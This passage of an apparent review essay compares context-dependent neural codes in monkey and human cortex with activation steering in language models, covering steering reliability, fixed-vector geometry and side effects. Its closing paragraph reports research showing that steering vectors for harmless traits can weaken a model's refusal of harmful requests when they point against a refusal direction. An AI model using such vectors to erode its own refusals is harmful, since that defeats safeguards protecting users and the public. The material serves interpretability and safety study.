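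To explain this, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network with feedback connections on a similar task. In their account, the network's dynamics determine which part of an incoming signal builds up into a choice. They describe this with a selection vector, s, which changes with context. In a simplified version, an input d moves the choice by s·d. Suppose motion pushes the activity by (1, 0) and colour by (0, 1). If s is (1, 0) when the task is to judge motion and (0, 1) when it is to judge colour, the same motion input moves the choice by 1 in the first context and by 0 in the second.

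In this example the parallelism score for motion is 1, but adding (1, 0) to the activity would change the choice in only one of the contexts. A feature is context-entangled if either its coding direction or its effect on behaviour changes with context. The parallelism score and CCGP can detect only the change in direction.

The recordings were less clear for colour. In one monkey it behaved like motion, but in the other the colour signal largely overlapped with the choice signal, so early filtering remained possible. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that the prefrontal code for context, decisions and sensory input changes during a trial. Activity first moves along a line as evidence builds up, then begins to rotate. A direction stable across contexts may therefore change over time.

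*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) traces a different way of handling context to how a network learns. The researchers trained simple networks to classify blobs by horizontal position in one task and vertical position in the other. When the connections started out strong, the hidden layer changed relatively little and represented both positions in both tasks (lazy learning). When they started out weak, the hidden layer reorganised and shrank its representation of whichever position was irrelevant (rich learning).

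Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks were more robust to noise and to the loss of dimensions. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation in the rich networks' hidden activity, and the networks could perform the task perfectly with only three of them. In the lazy networks, nine dimensions captured the same share of the variation, and the networks needed eight of them to perform the task perfectly.

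In brain scans, people judging trees by leaf or branch density showed activity patterns like those in the rich networks. Activity in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex varied mainly with the feature that mattered for the current task, and the patterns for the two tasks varied along perpendicular directions. In the two-variable model, the simplest case of a feature's signal shrinking when the feature is irrelevant is G = A. The coding direction is then 2A when the feature matters and has zero length when it does not, so a low-dimensional code does not guarantee a usable signal in every context.

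Flesch and colleagues originally reported similar shrinking in the monkeys that Mante and colleagues had recorded. *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (Flesch, Mante and colleagues, 2023), a joint paper by the two groups, corrects this. When motion was the relevant feature, its direction always matched the direction of the monkey's eye movement, so the strong eye-movement signal made relevant motion look stronger than irrelevant motion. The monkey data are consistent with little shrinking. The problem does not affect the human scans, because the button that people pressed did not depend consistently on the category they chose. The monkey and human results may differ because of the species, the brain area, the stimuli or the recording method.

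### The same measures in language models

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) adapts the hidden-rule task to text. A model reads a list of past trials, each with a nonsense word such as "baf", the correct answer ("left" or "right") and a payoff of 25 or 5 dollars. It then has to answer for a new word. The task uses four words, and the correct answer occasionally reverses for all of them without notice.

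The researchers tested 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a session as showing inference if, after the first trial under the new rule, the model did better than chance on the next word it had not yet seen under that rule. The models showed inference in 16.2 per cent of sessions, and larger models showed it more often. People showed it more often than the models, but the researchers had excluded 17 of the 58 human participants for low overall accuracy.

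For each session, Zeng and Wang took the models' activations just before the answer. They found that the identity of the word had almost the same coding direction under both rules. Its parallelism score was 0.95 in sessions without inference and 0.97 in sessions with it. The hidden context was less stable across words, and it differed between the two kinds of session:

| Coding of context across words | Without inference | With inference |
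|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding accuracy | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| CCGP | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Parallelism score | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The directions differed considerably despite the high CCGP. A cosine of 0.50 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If the perpendicular formula applied exactly, the interaction would be about 58 per cent as long as the main effect for context, compared with roughly 15 per cent for word identity. These figures are rough, because noise in the average activations lowers the score and choosing the best pairing can raise it. But they suggest that the same model can represent one variable in a nearly fixed direction and another in a direction that varies considerably.

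The results also varied with layer depth. In the upper third of the layers, the parallelism score for context was 0.45 without inference and 0.53 with it, and CCGP rose from 0.81 to 0.92. The lower layers already coded the word stably. Most of the study's scores come from activations joined across many layers, whereas a steering vector usually acts at one layer.

Zeng and Wang then fine-tuned the models, first training them to predict the answers and payoffs in new sequences of the same task, using nonsense words absent from the test. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent. The parallelism score for context, calculated across the combinations of answer and payoff, rose from 0.48 to 0.64, and CCGP rose from 0.59 to 0.67. The training did not target parallel directions, so this resembles what happened in the macaques' prefrontal cortex as they learned.

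They also tried the reverse, starting again from the original models, leaving out the usual training on text, and rewarding the models only for making the coding directions of context, answer and payoff parallel. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2 per cent. Accuracy on the first word that required inference rose from 45 to 63 per cent, compared with 77 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the lower layers this way had little effect, while training only the upper layers worked about as well as training all of them.

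This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that parallel directions help a model infer the rule. However, the training procedure had to use the true context and the correct answer to sort the activations into conditions. With this information, the models may have learned to represent the context and the answer more clearly, and that could explain part of the improvement instead of the directions becoming parallel.

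The task also differs greatly from the situations in which people steer models. It has four meaningless words and two contexts that reverse every answer, whereas a request for honest advice can vary in topic, language, speaker and purpose at once. Zeng and Wang measured the directions of words, rules, answers and payoffs, but not of honesty or refusal, and they did not add any of the measured directions to a model's activations. As with motion in the monkeys, even a parallelism score of 1 would not show that the same vector changes behaviour by the same amount in both contexts.

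## How cortex codes value, and what stimulating it does

Researchers have to intervene in the brain to learn whether pushing activity along a coding direction would change behaviour, because recordings cannot show this. The closest neuroscientists have come to steering a value is passing electric current through a monkey's brain while the animal chooses between drinks.

### What value means in a choice between juices

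In these experiments, value is how much an animal wants an offer, as inferred from its choices. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of peppermint tea, prefers four drops of tea to one of grape, and chooses each equally often when the tea offer is three drops. One drop of grape is then worth three drops of tea to this monkey, so the value of grape relative to tea is 3. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes that "subjective value" in this economic sense refers to what an individual chooses, not to conscious pleasure.

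Moral and safety values differ from juice values in two ways. Developers count lying as a fault in a model, whereas neither grape nor tea is the correct choice. Honesty is also a priority that applies to many choices, not a property of a single offer as juice value is, so its closest match is the exchange rate between the drinks. A vector for honesty should make a truthful answer count for more against a pleasing one, much as raising the relative value from 3 to 4 would do for grape against tea.

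### Neurons for offers and choices

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area above the eyes, in monkeys making such choices. They found three groups of neurons. The activity of offer value cells varies with the value of one of the two juices. Chosen juice cells signal which juice the monkey picks, and the activity of chosen value cells varies with the value of the juice it picks. The neurons' responses did not depend on which side of the screen each juice was on.

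The best argument that cells firing more for larger offers track value, and not only the amount of liquid, comes from sessions with different pairs of juices. Across these sessions, the ratio between the slopes of firing for the two juices rose and fell with their relative value. McDannald, Esber and colleagues (2014) describe this argument in a correction to an article in which they had suggested that features of the reward might explain such signals.

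The value code is also stable when the alternative changes. In the restaurant example from the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007), some of these neurons respond to steak the same way whether the other dish is salmon or lobster.

The strength of the signal does depend on context. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the slope of an offer value cell's response is inversely proportional to the range of values on offer. A cell that can vary its firing by 20 spikes per second might add 10 spikes per second for each unit of value when offers run from 0 to 2, but only 2 when they run from 0 to 10. In the two-variable model, this scaling is an interaction that lies along the main effect, so the coding vector changes length but not direction. Changing the range did not change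 the monkeys' preferences, so some later stage must correct for the change in slope.

### New juices, same neurons

Changing the juices has a larger effect. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, recorded 718 neurons while monkeys chose between juices A and B in one block of trials and between C and D in the next. The monkeys preferred A to B and C to D. Most cells kept their role in the second block, but an offer value cell now encoded the value of one of the new juices. Cells for A usually switched to C, and those for B to D. The cells kept their roles about as consistently as 387 neurons in control sessions, where the juices stayed the same.

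In a further experiment with 329 neurons, the second block offered A again, but against a juice C that the monkeys liked better. The cells that had signalled the value of A typically switched to signalling the value of C instead of following flavour, while the cells for B switched to A. A vector built in the first block to make A more attractive would presumably have favoured C in the second.

Whether the value code stays the same across contexts therefore depends on how we define the variable, as with the stones in Othello. The direction for "the value of juice A" changes between blocks, but the direction for "the value of the preferred juice" stays roughly the same. Even the second definition may be slightly wrong, because the preferred juice always came in a smaller range of amounts, and Xie and Padoa-Schioppa could not rule out that something other than preference determined which cells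 came to encode which juice.

They also assigned each neuron only the variable that best explained its activity, which cannot reveal mixing. Livi, Zhang and colleagues dropped the one-variable restriction for data from mice in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2026). Their earlier conclusions about how the layers of the cortex divide up the decision still held.

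### Keeping two offers apart

A monkey comparing two offers has to keep track of which value belongs to which side, or it may pick the wrong offer. This is an example of the binding problem.

The two-variable model shows why a fully shared value direction fails here. Let c be +1 for an offer on the left and −1 for one on the right. An offer of value x on the left contributes x·(A + G) + B to the activity, and an offer of value y on the right contributes y·(A − G) − B. If the two contributions add up, the total is

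(x + y)·A + (x − y)·G

The sum of the two values lies along A and their difference lies along G. If G is zero, offers worth 3 on the left and 1 on the right produce the same pattern as offers worth 1 on the left and 3 on the right. At best, the monkey's brain could tell that one offer is worth 3 and the other 1, but not which is which.

Perpendicular directions solve this problem, but a readout trained on left offers then gives no information about the value of right ones. The table compares three cases. In all of them, the value directions for the two sides, A + G and A − G, have length 1.

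| Cosine between left and right value directions | Distance between the patterns for "3 left, 1 right" and "1 left, 3 right" | Response of a readout trained on the left to one unit of value on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 0 |

With partly overlapping directions, the brain can tell the two arrangements apart and still apply much of what it learned on one side to the other. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) analyze this for noisy neurons in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*. The rate at which a decoder attaches values to the wrong sides depends on the noise and the nonlinear part of the code, but not on the linear part. This fits the formula, where swapping x and y reverses the G term and leaves the A term unchanged. Errors in generalizing to the other side become rarer as the linear part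 grows and more common as the nonlinear part grows. A code can keep both kinds of error low if both parts are large compared with the noise, though this gets harder as the number of features or values per feature increases.

Johnston and colleagues looked for such a code in 929 neurons from five reward-related brain areas of six macaques. Each monkey saw two gambles one after the other, on opposite sides of a screen, and then chose one by looking at it. The gambles differed in the chance of winning and the amount of juice. A model with an interaction between value and side gave the best fit for 10 to 19 per cent of neurons, depending on the area.

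In all five areas, the value directions for left and right offers were less similar than noise alone would explain. Their correlation (the cosine between them, as in the parallelism score) was significantly above zero in every area except the posterior cingulate cortex. A decoder trained to tell high from low offers on one side did better than chance when tested on the other side.

Time affected the direction for an offer's value more than side did. The first and second offers' values had similar directions while each offer was on the screen. But while the monkey looked at the second offer, the direction for the remembered first offer's value had no detectable overlap with the direction for the second's. The direction for an offer's value can therefore turn by about 90 degrees within a couple of seconds, as the monkey goes from seeing the offer to remembering it.

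Some evidence suggests that this geometry affects choices. On trials where the monkey picked the worse offer, activity in the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex was less consistent with the correct side having the better offer. But the analysis used only 12 sessions, two of them from the posterior cingulate, and a third area showed no such effect. An earlier version of the work, *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023), compared sessions and found that monkeys made slightly more bad choices in those where the two value directions overlapped more (correlations of 0.15 to 0.21). This held in the delays after the offers but not while the offers were on the screen.

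The two versions differ on which area lacked a significant nonlinear part for side. It was the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex in the earlier version and the ventral striatum in the later one. Partial overlap across the whole reward system is therefore a safer conclusion than any claim about one region.

The results also conflict with the juice experiments, where the side an offer appeared on did not matter, and with *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. When one offer is grape and the other is tea, the brain can use the type of juice to keep their values apart. In the gambling task, both offers were for the same kind of reward, so only side and time distinguished them.

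### Passing current through the cortex

In a classic 1990 experiment, Salzman, Britten and Newsome showed that stimulation can bias a perceptual decision. They stimulated the middle temporal area, which processes visual motion, while monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Neurons in this area that prefer the same direction of motion are grouped in small columns, so a weak current can excite a group with the same preference. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) summarises this and later work, in which currents of 10 microamps or more biased the monkeys' judgements. At 40 microamps or more, the judgements also became more variable, probably because the current reached columns that preferred other directions.

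The orbitofrontal cortex has no such columns, and neurons for different juices are intermingled. A current there excites cells for both juices about equally, so the effects might be expected to cancel out. In experiments published in 2020, the same group got around this by using the fact that cells adapt their firing to the range of offers. Suppose the current raises firing by 5 per cent of its range in both groups of cells. If the offers of A span 10 units of value and those of B span 4, this adds the equivalent of 0.5 to the value of A and 0.2 to the value of B. The monkey should then lean towards A by 0.3 units, and towards B if the ranges are reversed.

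The researchers ran 97 sessions with two monkeys, applying 50 microamps for one second while both offers were on the screen. As predicted, the change in relative value correlated with the difference between the ranges, at 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so the difference accounted for about 28 and 8 per cent of the variation between sessions. In 33 cases they ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode left in place, changing only the amounts on offer, and the bias usually moved with the ranges. The same current at the same spot therefore affected the monkey's preference differently depending on what else was on offer in that session.

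In other sessions, the monkeys saw the two offers one at a time and the researchers stimulated during one of them. The 2022 study added 91 sessions at much lower currents. The effects changed with the current, and not simply by getting stronger:

| Current (microamps) | Bias towards the juice with the wider range | Bias against the offer on the screen | More variable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | No | No clear effect | Yes, during the second offer |
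| 25 | Weak | Little or none | No |
| 50 | Strongest | Yes | No |
| 100 or more | No | Strongest | Yes, during the second offer |

The monkey can only compare the offers once it has seen the second one, so Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the weakest currents disrupted the comparison without changing the values. They suggest that these currents mainly excite inhibitory cells, which have lower thresholds. Strong currents can trigger spikes that travel backwards along nerve fibres and cancel natural ones. These explanations are tentative, but the pattern makes it hard to treat current as an adjustable strength like the α of a steering vector.

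The effects of stimulation also vary with the site and the value of the offer. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) reports stimulation at 56 sites in the ventral striatum, a reward area below the cortex, while monkeys decided whether to take the first object they saw. Stimulation made them more likely to take the object at some sites and less likely at others. Both effects occurred mostly with objects of medium value, which could happen even if the code did not change with value. On a logistic curve, stimulation that raises the chance of taking an object from 50 to 62 per cent would raise a 95 per cent chance only to 97.

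*Neuromodulation of risk preferences encoded in human orbitofrontal cortex activity* (Skular, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that targeted stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex made people more risk-averse. Of the human results, this one comes closest to a change in a general priority. An attitude to risk applies to many different offers, so it resembles a model's values more than the appeal of one juice does.

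### Choosing which neurons to affect

Optogenetics offers finer control than an electrode because researchers genetically modify a chosen type of neuron so that light switches it on or off. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues used it in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020) to shut down the lateral orbital area, the mouse counterpart of the monkey region, by exciting its inhibitory cells. The relative value of the juices changed erratically and choices became more variable. According to Ballesta and colleagues, the mice fell back on habits such as repeating their last choice.

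Studies in rats conflict on whether economic choice depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the medial part without changing the rats' choices. They had earlier found the same for the lateral part. The medial inactivation did disrupt a different task, so the method was working. But Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed activity in both the ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum to make economic decisions. The results may differ because of the exact area studied or the task used.

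These experiments test whether a region is necessary for a choice. Switching off a whole region removes the value signal along with everything else the region does, so it cannot show what shifting that signal in a particular direction would do.

### Why an electrode is not a steering vector

An electrode excites whatever neurons are near its tip, whether their firing rises or falls with value. Among offer value cells, those whose firing rises outnumber those whose firing falls by roughly three to one. Take four cells for juice A, three that fire more as its value rises and one that fires less, and four similar cells for juice B. Making A more attractive relative to B means moving the activity along

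(1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1)

A current that excites all eight cells equally adds (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which is perpendicular to the coding direction for relative value (the cosine is 0). The current biases the choice only because the same extra firing represents more value for a juice with a wider value range. A steering vector, by contrast, can raise some coordinates and lower others by different amounts.

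The stimulation results are therefore weak evidence about whether one direction could control value in every context. The bias in the orbitofrontal cortex depended on context, but range adaptation can produce that dependence even if every coding direction stays fixed. The bias in the middle temporal area matched what the stimulated neurons code more closely, but neurons that code similar things are grouped together there, and the decision was about motion rather than value.

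A direct test would measure the coding direction for value in one context, reproduce that pattern of activity in another, and compare how far the monkey's choices move. To reproduce the pattern, researchers would have to excite some neurons and quieten others in the right proportions, often when those neurons lie side by side. None of the experiments described here did this, although the equivalent step in a language model takes one line of code.

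## What one fixed vector does when the code depends on context

The four results below describe what to expect from a fixed steering vector when the relevant direction changes with context. They follow from elementary geometry, not from published experiments, and hold only for small pushes.

### The effect of a small push

Take some measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds that a model gives the honest answer instead of the dishonest one. In context c, let r_c be the direction in activation space that raises this measure fastest, with a length equal to the rate of increase. Adding a small vector v to the activation then changes the measure by about

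r_c·v

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the same approximation to motivate its methods.

The direction r_c can differ from the coding direction. The coding direction describes how activations differ between honest and dishonest answers, while r_c describes how the later layers respond to a change in activations. In the monkeys that judged motion or colour, the coding direction for motion stayed almost the same in both contexts. In Mante and colleagues' account, the selection vector, which corresponds to r_c, changed between contexts.

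### When one vector can help everywhere

If r_c is (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in another, the two directions are perpendicular, but v = (1, 1) has an effect of 1 in both. If the second direction is (−1, 0) instead, any vector that increases honesty in one context reduces it by the same amount in the other. This exact reversal is the simplest way for a fixed vector to fail, and it is worth looking for in language models, for example as a conversation goes on. If three contexts have directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, a fixed vector can increase honesty in any two of them but not in all three.

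By Gordan's theorem, some fixed vector helps in every context unless a weighted sum of the r_c is zero, with weights that are non-negative and not all zero. If there is such a sum, the effects of any v, summed with the same weights, are also zero, so they can't all be positive. If there is no such sum, let p be the shortest weighted average of the r_c. Then v = p helps in every context, because if its effect were zero or negative in one of them, moving p slightly towards that context's r_c would give a shorter average.

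In a space with thousands of dimensions, a few directions will rarely cancel exactly by chance. The argument from cortex therefore has a gap, because a direction that depends on context does not by itself rule out control with a fixed vector.

But the usual method, averaging activation differences over the training examples, may not find the vector that works. Suppose two contexts have directions r₁ and r₂, each of length 1, with a cosine of −0.2, and 90 per cent of the examples come from the first context. If each example's activation difference points along its context's direction, the average is 0.9r₁ + 0.1r₂. This vector has an effect of 0.88 in the first context and −0.08 in the second, where it pushes slightly the wrong way. The vector r₁ + r₂ has an effect of 0.8 in both.

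### The length of a shared vector

Even when a shared vector exists, it may have to be long. Let there be n contexts whose directions all have length 1 and the same cosine ρ with one another. The shortest vector that has an effect of 1 in every context has length

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

To see why, let R be the sum of the n directions. The effects of v must add up to n, so v·R = n. The shortest such v points along R and has length n/|R|. Since |R|² = n(1 + (n − 1)ρ), this gives the formula.

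For ten contexts, the length is 3.16 if the directions are perpendicular and 1.35 if their cosine is 0.5. As contexts are added, the length grows without limit in the perpendicular case but stays below 1.42 when the cosine is 0.5. Moderate overlap between directions therefore makes a fixed vector much more practical.

### Acting in one context and sparing another

Sometimes an engineer wants steering to work in only some contexts. For example, a vector that makes a model more cautious about medical doses should not make it more cautious about recipes. It then helps if the model represents caution along different directions in the two contexts, because a fixed vector can have a component along one and be perpendicular to the other. If both directions have unit length and their cosine similarity is ρ, the shortest vector with an effect of 1 in one context and 0 in the other has length 1/√(1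 − ρ²).

| Cosine between the two directions | Length for the same effect in both contexts | Length for an effect in one context only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Impossible |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1.15 |
| −0.9 | 4.47 | 2.29 |
| −1 | Impossible | Impossible |

When the two contexts share one direction, no fixed vector can steer the model in one context without also steering it in the other. The engineer then needs a gate, a rule that switches the steering on only in chosen contexts.

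### Side effects and larger pushes

The same formula gives the side effects. If u is the direction that raises some other behaviour fastest, adding αv changes that behaviour by about α(u·v). A longer vector can therefore have larger side effects.

Two vectors need not have the same side effect on each other's behaviours. Suppose the vectors for thoroughness and caution are (1, 0) and (1, 1), while the directions that raise these behaviours fastest are (1, −2) and (1, 0). Adding the thoroughness vector raises both behaviours by 1, while adding the caution vector raises caution by 1 but lowers thoroughness by 1.

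With larger pushes, the effect depends on curvature as well as slope. If steering at strength α changes honesty by α − α²/4, the effect peaks at α = 2, falls to zero at α = 4 and is negative beyond that. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures this kind of curvature in language models. It reports that typically 1 to 5 per cent of a difference-of-means vector's squared length lies along directions where steering is especially fragile, and that removing this part makes the vector more robust.

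The straight-line approximation can still hold over a useful range. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models at five strengths each time, using only strengths at which the text did not degenerate. The behaviours they scored changed almost in proportion to the strength.

### Agreement between training examples

If a behaviour has a similar direction in every context, the activation differences from individual training examples should point roughly the same way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether this agreement predicts successful steering.

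The study follows up 2024 work by Daniel Tan and colleagues, who found that steering often pushed individual answers the wrong way, and that behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in another. Part of the explanation was that models favoured particular answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No".

Braun tested steering vectors in Llama 2 7B using 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set testing a different behaviour. For each set, Braun built a difference-of-means steering vector from 250 pairs of activations. Directional agreement is the average cosine between each pair's difference and this vector. Braun measured success by how far the vector raised the target answer's score relative to the other answer's on 500 new questions.

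When agreement was higher, steering had larger average effects and pushed fewer answers away from the target behaviour. Overall, it pushed about a third of answers away, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

Braun also found that the difference for a typical pair was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones. The steering vector is the average of these differences, and differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If all the differences had the same length and the same cosine ρ with one another, the ratio of their length to the steering vector's would be √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)), the same expression as for the length of a shared vector. With the 500 pairs Braun used for this comparison, a ratio of 2 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 and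 a ratio of 4 to about 0.06.

These cosines probably exaggerate the disagreement between pairs. Taken at face value, they mean that even the most steerable behaviours are far from having a single direction. But the two activations in a pair differ in the answer letter as well as the behaviour, and the letter that shows the behaviour is "A" in some questions and "B" in others. The letter's contribution to the difference therefore reverses between those questions, which lowers the cosines even if the direction for the behaviour is the same in all of them.

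Agreement may also accompany successful steering because something else causes both. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour made the differences agree more, but no type of prompt clearly produced better steering. A shared instruction probably adds a similar difference to every pair, regardless of how the model handles an ordinary question.

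*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter paper from the same project. It reports that vectors from different types of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This is possible because only the part of v along r_c affects the behaviour. If r_c is (1, 1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect even though they are perpendicular to each other.

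Braun also found that steering tended to be more reliable when the two groups of activations were better separated along the steering vector. The discriminability index, d′, measures this separation as the distance between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the averages are 2 apart, d′ is 4 when the spread is 0.5 but only 1 when the spread is 2.

Hundia and colleagues used d′ to choose where to steer their three newer models. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ gave a median of 97 per cent of the improvement available from searching all 22 layers. The method also worked for longer, free-form answers, with medians of 90 to 100 per cent. But the position of a free-form answer's activation along the steering vector did not consistently predict whether steering would succeed on that answer. A high average separation, as measured by d′, can therefore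 help choose a layer without showing which inputs will respond.

Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between steering success and the size of the difference between the average activations. This need not contradict the results for d′, because d′ can be low even when that difference is large, if the activations are widely spread.

### What a successful push changes

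Steering may produce the intended answer by making certain words more likely, without changing the model's internal representation of the task. Shih, Winnicki and Darve tested this with function vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). Researchers make a function vector by showing a model examples of a task and averaging the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They then add the vector to the residual stream.

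The researchers gave each of two models one task. Qwen put verbs into the past tense, and Llama translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a new word. In a second version of the prompt, the answers were shuffled among the examples, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers then tried to restore the correct answer by changing the activation at the last token of the shuffled prompt.

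In the table, a score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means the same improvement as replacing that token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. Each score is an average over 64 new prompts.

| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Add the task's function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add one of three other meaningful directions at the same length | 0.612 to 0.665 | Between −0.316 and 0.085 |
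| Add a random direction at the same length | 0.175 | Between −0.316 and 0.085 |
| Add the function vector at a natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Substitute the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |

Only the task's own vector worked in Llama, but in Qwen the other meaningful directions worked at least as well, including the function vector for a different task. A change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a vector is specific to that behaviour, unless researchers also test other vectors of the same length.

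The successful function vectors were also much longer than the median difference between the model's activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. That difference was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama, and the vectors were 77 and 26 times longer. When shortened to match these differences, they had almost no effect. If effects were exactly proportional to length, the shortened vectors would have scored 0.007 in Qwen, as they did, and 0.032 in Llama, about twice the actual score. Their failure could therefore mean only that these vectors have a weak effect for their length, at least in Qwen. It still shows that adding the full-length vectors did not recreate the activation the model normally has at that point.

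Shih and colleagues also kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. The vector's effect did not reverse with the labels, and part of it stayed tied to the same literal label. In terms of r_c, a push towards the same word under both labellings helps the correct answer under one and harms it under the other. A vector for honesty could fail in the same way if it pushes the model towards "Yes".

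The same researchers show that an edit can work better. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one, then edited part of the activation at the point where the model had just written the state, without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after a similar edit in random directions. The result also changed when the next move changed. But the edit depended on the current state, so this was not fixed steering.

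The function-vector results come from one task in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well on it. The results don't show how often steering vectors for honesty or refusal behave the same way.

### Easy to read, hard to steer

Weights that decode a variable perfectly can still make a poor steering vector. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) studied models that could use tools such as a code interpreter while solving problems. The models began each step with a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code", and the researchers steered them at the mark that introduces the heading.

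In Llama 3.1 70B, a trained linear readout perfectly separated the activations for "Code" from those for "Reasoning" on validation data. Steering with the readout's direction left the model making 1.235 tool calls per maths problem, compared with only 0.235 when steering with the difference of means.

A readout may classify two groups of activations well even though a push along its direction has little effect on the model's next step. This could happen if the groups differ by 3 on one axis, where the activations are widely spread, and by 1 on another, where they hardly vary. A readout trained to classify them would rely mainly on the second axis, but the later layers might use the first to determine the next step.

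Chen and colleagues also tested whether a vector works in a format other than the one it was built from, using Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems. A vector built from steps with ordinary headings still removed 64 per cent of tool calls when the model had to write each step as structured data. A vector built from the structured format removed only 15.5 per cent when the model used headings. Vectors for the same behaviour can therefore differ widely in how well they work in a new format.

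The best activations for building a vector may come from just before a behaviour becomes visible in the text. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared different sources for vectors that made three models mention a topic, adopt a style, refuse or talk nonsense. A run counted as a success if the output showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, before the model answered, succeeded 48 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 20 per cent for vectors taken from answers that already showed the behaviour. Vectors averaged over the whole prompt and answer succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what it has already written.

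### Side effects on other behaviours

Ong and colleagues measured side effects for 67 behaviours, including conciseness, refusal and admitting uncertainty. They found vectors that reliably changed 47 to 52 of these behaviours, depending on the model, and applied them to prompts ranging from coding problems to borderline harmful requests. Another language model scored every response for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale.

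Each vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007. One pattern, in which many vectors made responses either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation.

The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in their side effects on each other's behaviours, and the best of five other similarity measures explained only 23 per cent. No measure of similarity can fully predict these effects, because similarity is the same in both directions while the effects can differ. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. In one case, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty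 made it less thorough.

Ong and colleagues forecast side effects by estimating how a push would change the activations a few layers later, then applying a linear readout for each behaviour. This amounts to computing u·v with an estimated u. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign.

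Most of the remaining error came from the readouts, which the researchers had trained to recognise behaviours in ordinary text. They checked this by steering the models, measuring the resulting change in activations and applying the readouts to that change. In the smallest model, the resulting predictions had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual side effects, compared with 0.65 when the readouts were fitted to the measured effects of other vectors. As with tool use, the best direction for recognising a behaviour differed from the one that predicted how it would change. The forecasts also averaged over prompts, so they could miss side effects that reverse from one context to another.

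Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering towards apparently harmless traits can have the side effect of making a model refuse fewer harmful requests. They compared each steering vector with a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The more a vector pointed against this direction, the more it weakened refusal. In the test where the effect was clearest, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in the vectors' effects on refusal in five of six models, but almost none in the smallest model.

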